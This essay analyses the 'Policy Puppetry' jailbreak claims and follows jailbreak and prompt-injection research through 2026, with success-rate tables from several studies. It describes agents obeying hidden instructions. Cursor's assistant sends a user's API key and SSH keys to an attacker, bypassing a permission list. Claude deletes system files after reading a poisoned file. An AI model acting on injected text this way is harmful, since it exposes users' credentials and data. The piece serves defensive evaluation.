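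Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 openly available models, ten times each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary, harmless prompts internally. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar pairs. The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator became more effective against the original. Because the imitator had learned nothing from the other model about refusing, they concluded that jailbreaks exploit a more fundamental flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training.

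HiddenLayer's inference that the models share a flaw is therefore reasonable, but its tests could not show where the flaw lies. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, which they did not do.

### Can developers patch it?

Sestito described two poor options for developers. They could train the model further to resist the technique, but this tends to make another trick possible and may harm performance on legitimate tasks. Or they could remove the relevant text from the training data, which she said had already proved infeasible for other undesirable content. At a HiddenLayer webinar on 8 May 2025, speakers added that retraining takes months and that nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. The attendee's notes that sushantvema (2025) published as *Policy Puppetry* give the conclusion as "Practically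 speaking… this can't be patched."

That claim is too strong if "this" means a particular prompt. The speakers accepted that companies could block specific attacks on models they host, and CERT reported that companies had changed their services to stop the two jailbreaks in its note. It is more plausible if it means that developers cannot rule out every variation.

A shared flaw can persist while becoming much harder to exploit, and a table of "yes" entries doesn't show that change. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. His team had broken every model it tried, but it needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the older of the two and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one. He attributed such gains mainly to companies' targeted investment in separate classifiers or extra training,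 rather than to models becoming more capable.

### "Incapable of truly self-monitoring"

McCauley and colleagues made two distinct claims about safety training. The more modest one is that relying solely on RLHF is a mistake. A few clear failures are enough to establish this, because they show that a model trained with RLHF can still produce what it should refuse. HiddenLayer's examples show this even without success rates.

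The other claim is that language models are "incapable of truly self-monitoring for dangerous content". Failures under one technique cannot prove this, because it is a claim about what models can ever do. The three reasoning models are also slight evidence against it, because something stopped the unadjusted prompt in each case, though HiddenLayer did not establish whether that was the model or a filter around it.

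Gleave said in the podcast that testers can usually jailbreak a model, but that "it's really hard to get it to shut up" about the harmful task in its written reasoning. If so, a model can often recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway, and a separate monitor that reads the reasoning can then stop the answer. This goes against the idea that models cannot detect danger at all, but it supports HiddenLayer's advice not to leave the decision to the model alone.

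### The case for outside tools

The last step of the argument depends on what "additional security tools" means. A developer can put its own classifiers around its model, and several already did. In May 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said in The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) that Claude's protections consist of many layers, "including model training and guardrails built on top of the model". The failure of safety training is a reason to have such layers, but it does not by itself justify buying them from a security company.

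HiddenLayer did not say which of the 21 models it tested behind their developers' filters. At least one, Copilot, is a finished product rather than a bare model. If filters were in place, the successful jailbreaks got past them too, and the results show weaknesses in those filters as well as in safety training.

The report's only evidence for HiddenLayer's own product is an image captioned as its platform detecting the attack. The report gives no detection rate for unfamiliar variations and no false-alarm count. At the webinar, HiddenLayer's speakers warned that other projects' detectors could catch the published examples but miss altered versions. The same doubt applies to HiddenLayer's product, since the image is only of it detecting a prompt the company wrote itself.

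The company's other research strengthens this doubt, because KROP and TokenBreak both describe ways around filters. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, later reported HiddenLayer's finding that a language model used as a filter can share the weakness of the model it guards. The positions are compatible if nobody expects a filter to stop every attack, since an attacker then has to defeat two defences with different faults. But this is an argument for using defences whose failure rates someone has measured.

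HiddenLayer had an obvious interest in the conclusion. The report recommends the company's AI Security Platform, and a post by Chris Sestito, the chief executive, ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. Sestito told TechSpective that it was "critical for enterprises and governments to adopt dedicated AI security solutions". One Hacker News user dismissed the report as an "advertorial".

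In September 2026 HiddenLayer announced that it had raised $100 million from investors including Microsoft's venture fund, and that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold. It also said that it helps a leading provider of frontier models with security, so it now earns money from the kind of company whose training it criticised. This commercial interest is a good reason to ask for more evidence for the final step, which the company supported least and stood to gain most from. It does not make the test results false, and sceptics could check those using the published prompts.

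### First reactions

Much of the press repeated the broad version of the claim. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* and Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, on the website Futurism, included no independent test and no reply from any developer. McCauley and colleagues did not mention notifying the companies beforehand, though HiddenLayer had notified Google in 2024.

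The closest thing to a developer's response is DeepSeek's statement to CERT about the other jailbreaks, dated four weeks before HiddenLayer's report. DeepSeek had concluded that the model made up the "system prompt" in the example it received. It considered the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT had received no statement from the six other companies listed in its note, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CERT rated the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

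Much of the Hacker News discussion was about whether harmful text from a chatbot matters. One user argued that a model that produces bomb instructions is no more dangerous than a library book containing them, and that safety is a property of actions, not information. CPO Magazine also observed that people could find most such material with fairly simple searches. This objection is strong against HiddenLayer's statement that "anyone with a keyboard" could now learn to enrich uranium, because HiddenLayer did not show that the answers were accurate or added anything to public sources. The objection would be weaker against a model that could correct a user's mistakes over a long project, which a book cannot do.

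Another user replied that the text is a low-stakes test of control. He asked why anyone should trust developers to stop a model from "executing a harmful action" if they cannot stop it from saying something. HiddenLayer made a similar argument at the webinar, where speakers said they had originally devised the technique to attack agents, which are models that can use other software. They showed a recording in which Claude, operating a computer, was asked to summarise a file. The file contained a Policy Puppetry attack, and Claude ran a command that deleted the system's files.

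That recording is better evidence for the concern about control than any of the forbidden text, though it shows only one case and gives no success rate. Developers can also defend against harmful actions in a way they can't against harmful text. As a third user pointed out, they can restrict which commands a model may send, so that a harmful command fails even if the model has been persuaded to try it. Policy Puppetry gives developers good reason not to rely on a model's refusal alone to prevent dangerous actions, but it does not show that they have no other way to control what the model does.

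## How the claims have fared from mid-2025 to December 2026

At their webinar in May 2025, HiddenLayer's speakers argued that weaknesses like the one behind Policy Puppetry matter most when a model can act. At the end of July, Schulz, Yeung and Bonner (2025) demonstrated this on a commercial code editor in *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor*. Cursor's built-in AI assistant can read and change a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer.

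### Stealing keys through Cursor

In the first demonstration, a programmer asked Cursor to download a project from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set it up. The project's introductory file contained instructions that GitHub's web page did not display. Cursor's model read the file and, following the instructions, found an OpenAI access key among the programmer's files and sent it to the attacker. The researchers had switched on Auto-Run, a mode in which Cursor runs commands without asking. They had also listed the command that sent the key as one that still needed the user's permission, but Cursor ran it anyway.

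The model gave text in a downloaded file the same authority as a user's request, which instruction-hierarchy training should prevent. The code that checked commands against the list also contained a mistake, which another security firm, BackSlash, had found independently.

Auto-Run is off by default, and Cursor warns users who turn it on, but the second demonstration worked without Auto-Run. Cursor let its assistant use many features without asking permission because each seemed harmless, and the researchers combined two of them to steal the programmer's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

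In the Gemini demonstrations of 2024, a victim had to believe a false alert and type in a password. In the Cursor attacks, the victim only had to ask for help with a project for the theft to occur. These attacks also complicate the usual advice to restrict what a model may do. Cursor had such restrictions, but one contained a bug and the others covered each feature separately.

Schulz and colleagues reported the flaws to Cursor, which released patches in version 1.3. They thanked the company for responding quickly and waited for the release before publishing their post. Google had closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix", but Cursor's decision was easier because real credentials left the computer and Cursor's programmers could fix specific pieces of code. Those fixes do not stop a model from treating a stranger's text as its user's request.

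The evidence consists of recorded demonstrations with no success rates. Schulz and colleagues wrote that Policy Puppetry could also defeat the instruction hierarchy, but they used another method in the Cursor attacks, so those attacks do not test Policy Puppetry further. A video shows HiddenLayer's own product stopping a malicious project and allowing a harmless one, but it gives no error rates.

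*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) compared seven AI tools that can use outside software. It focused on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description a model reads to learn how to use a tool.

| Tool | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Code | Low to medium |
| Gemini CLI | Medium |
| Cursor, Continue | Medium to high |
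| Cline | High |
| Langflow | Low to high |

These ratings are judgements based on earlier reports, and a history of severe flaws counts against a tool even after a patch. Cursor's rating therefore does not show that HiddenLayer's attacks still worked. But Huang and colleagues also ran their own tests, in which Cursor was highly susceptible to poisoned tools. They considered it risky to use with untrusted code despite the release of version 1.3, and noted that approval prompts lose their value when a tired user clicks "Approve All".

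### Policy Puppetry as a baseline

HiddenLayer's 2025 table showed whether Policy Puppetry worked on a model, but not how often. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) reported some success rates in *Strong but Brittle*, where they compared HiddenLayer's published template with new attacks they were developing on reasoning models. Their main targets were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two publicly downloadable models that OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules before answering.

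The table gives the share of harmful requests on which the template worked, averaged over four automated judges.

| Test set | Requests | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| CatQA | 550 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 6.3% | 10.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe the success rate as below 10%. That is true of all 1,883 requests pooled, where the rate is about 8% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger, but not of HarmBench alone. The HarmBench rate also depends heavily on the judge. For the smaller model, it was 13% under one judge and 35.5% under another. In a separate check of 40 requests from JBB-Behaviors, five people rated the harm in the smaller model's replies to the template at zero.

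The template did better on three other reasoning models, with figures of 16–24% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 22–33% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 38–41% for a small model derived from DeepSeek R1. It is unclear what these figures measure. The table's caption refers to harm scores, which grade how specific and harmful a reply is, but elsewhere the paper calls one figure from the table a success rate.

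Even so, the results seriously weaken the strong version of HiddenLayer's claim. A prompt that supposedly worked on almost every leading model failed on more than nine in ten requests to two models released a few months later. The main tests ran on local copies with no company filter, so the resistance came from the models' own training.

The same experiments support HiddenLayer's more general worry. Chen and colleagues' strongest new attack succeeded on about 90% of requests to each model. OpenAI's training had made one published attack mostly ineffective, but it had not made the models hard to jailbreak.

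### "Still works on every major model"

In autumn 2026 HiddenLayer's news page carried a summary of a podcast interview with its chief executive, Chris Sestito. According to the summary, he discussed why a jailbreak the company had published two years earlier "still works on every major model". The summary does not name the jailbreak or the models and gives no success rate. Policy Puppetry is the most likely candidate, though it was only about eighteen months old. KROP was about the right age, but Martin and Yeung had not presented it as a jailbreak for every model.

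The statement is doubtful if it refers to the exact wording of the original prompt, partly because of the gpt-oss results. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report on its tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) likewise wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

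The statement is more plausible if it refers to the general technique, adapted to each model. Timm and colleagues found that the mechanism behind a public jailbreak often still works in a new form. They collected 67 techniques, including imitations of authority and policy, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The attacks covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

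FAR.AI first tested each attack on eight harmful requests in an area. It tested attacks that succeeded on at least half of these on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half on the full set of 72. It then applied its three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak to the results on the full set.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
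|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. A year earlier, FAR.AI had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped OpenAI and Anthropic address them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). But newer models are not always safer. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten biological jailbreaks that expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but did no better in the other four areas.

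Some attacks could still jailbreak Claude or GPT despite the zero success rates. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which they expected to do better against the strongest targets. Their automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers found in a sample.

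Other tests did find individual failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that automated attacks that searched for better wording succeeded in between 5.0% and 8.8% of attempts on three recent Claude models. Fixed templates, the category that includes Policy Puppetry, succeeded least often. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported that two of their own attacks worked on 29% and 38% of 100 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be correct because Chen and colleagues counted any reply that scored above 0.1 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, while FAR.AI required a detailed and relevant answer to most of the requests in an especially dangerous area.

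An independent researcher tested a different jailbreak, built in September 2025 from published techniques, on 23 models from seven providers. He used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks and counted a reply as a success only if it got a perfect score for harmful detail. The jailbreak succeeded on 84–100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models. It had no confirmed full successes on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, or on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

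Two models from HiddenLayer's 2025 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, complied with 99–100% of requests, so their successors had improved greatly. Part of that improvement may be specific to this jailbreak, because the researcher had been reporting it to affected companies since September 2025.

HiddenLayer's statement could therefore be true if "works" means someone can adapt the technique to get at least one harmful answer from each model. It is unlikely to be true if "works" means the jailbreak is universal on each model, which is what HiddenLayer claimed for Policy Puppetry in 2025. HiddenLayer's summary gives no evidence that the statement is true in either sense.

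### Indirect injection and repeated attempts

Tests of indirect prompt injection also show large differences between models. In one public competition, entrants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, or roughly 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are hard to compare with those from other tests, even for a single model. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, while Anthropic tested the model as a browser assistant.

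| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, share of all attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan, one strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser assistant, model alone, share of attacks | 8.0% |
| Browser assistant with improved safeguards, share of attacks | 1.4% |

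The competition's figure counts all of its entrants' attempts, including weak or experimental ones, while Gray Swan's single attempt used an attack known to be strong. Anthropic's simulated attacker combined methods known to be effective and had 100 attempts in each environment, but the company reported the share of attacks that worked, not the chance that at least one would work.

Jailbreak tests try to elicit forbidden answers rather than unauthorised actions, and their results also depend on the length of the conversation. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models with single messages and with longer exchanges and found that the two methods ranked the models differently.

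If each attempt at an injection had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 4.7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 99%. The measured figure of 63% is lower because attempts are not independent. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack on a hard one helps less.

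The rates had fallen by July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures that compare several models on one benchmark, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies as Gray Swan's.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
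| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark was the best model from another company, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, although it had resisted every universal jailbreak FAR.AI tried. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to resistance to injection, which a developer building an assistant like Cursor needs to measure.

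The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 2% in similar ones. Schneier on Security's post welcomed the progress but took it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in every case. A reader replied that the paper cited for this was about jailbreaks, and that a differently designed model might separate trusted from untrusted text. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

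### Better training or better guards?

HiddenLayer's central claim is about safety training, but most of these tests measured complete services, which may also include guard models and other filters. Timm and colleagues attributed the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month after the Policy Puppetry report, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent in July. FAR.AI's tests could not show how much each layer contributed.

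Anthropic's browser tests come closer because they report the share of attacks that succeeded against each model, with and without added safeguards.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

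Without safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 reduced successful attacks by about 42%. Adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 reduced them by about 86%. Most of the protection in this test came from outside the model, which supports HiddenLayer's advice not to rely on training alone. But the old safeguards had reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by only 5%, so adding a layer does not always help much. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product, and the two models differ in more than their safety training.

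In the test of 23 models, Meta's service returned no text for 114 of the 179 jailbreak attempts on Muse Spark 1.1 when reasoning was off, which suggests that a filter blocked them. None of the other 65 attempts produced a confirmed full answer, so the model itself probably refused many of them. When reasoning was on, the service blocked all 179.

Reasoning reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 99% to 24% on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 92% to 99%. Policy Puppetry's weaker results on some reasoning models in 2025 were an early sign that reasoning could help, but the benefit evidently depends on whether a model uses its reasoning to consider the risk.

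In his December 2025 talk, Davies reported that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

Training can still make models much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 5, its published account of the model's tests, that the largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing. In these uses, a model can act on injected instructions, as Cursor's did.

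Guard models offer much less protection when people can download a model and run it themselves, because they can leave the guard out. The model's training is then the only defence its developer can count on.
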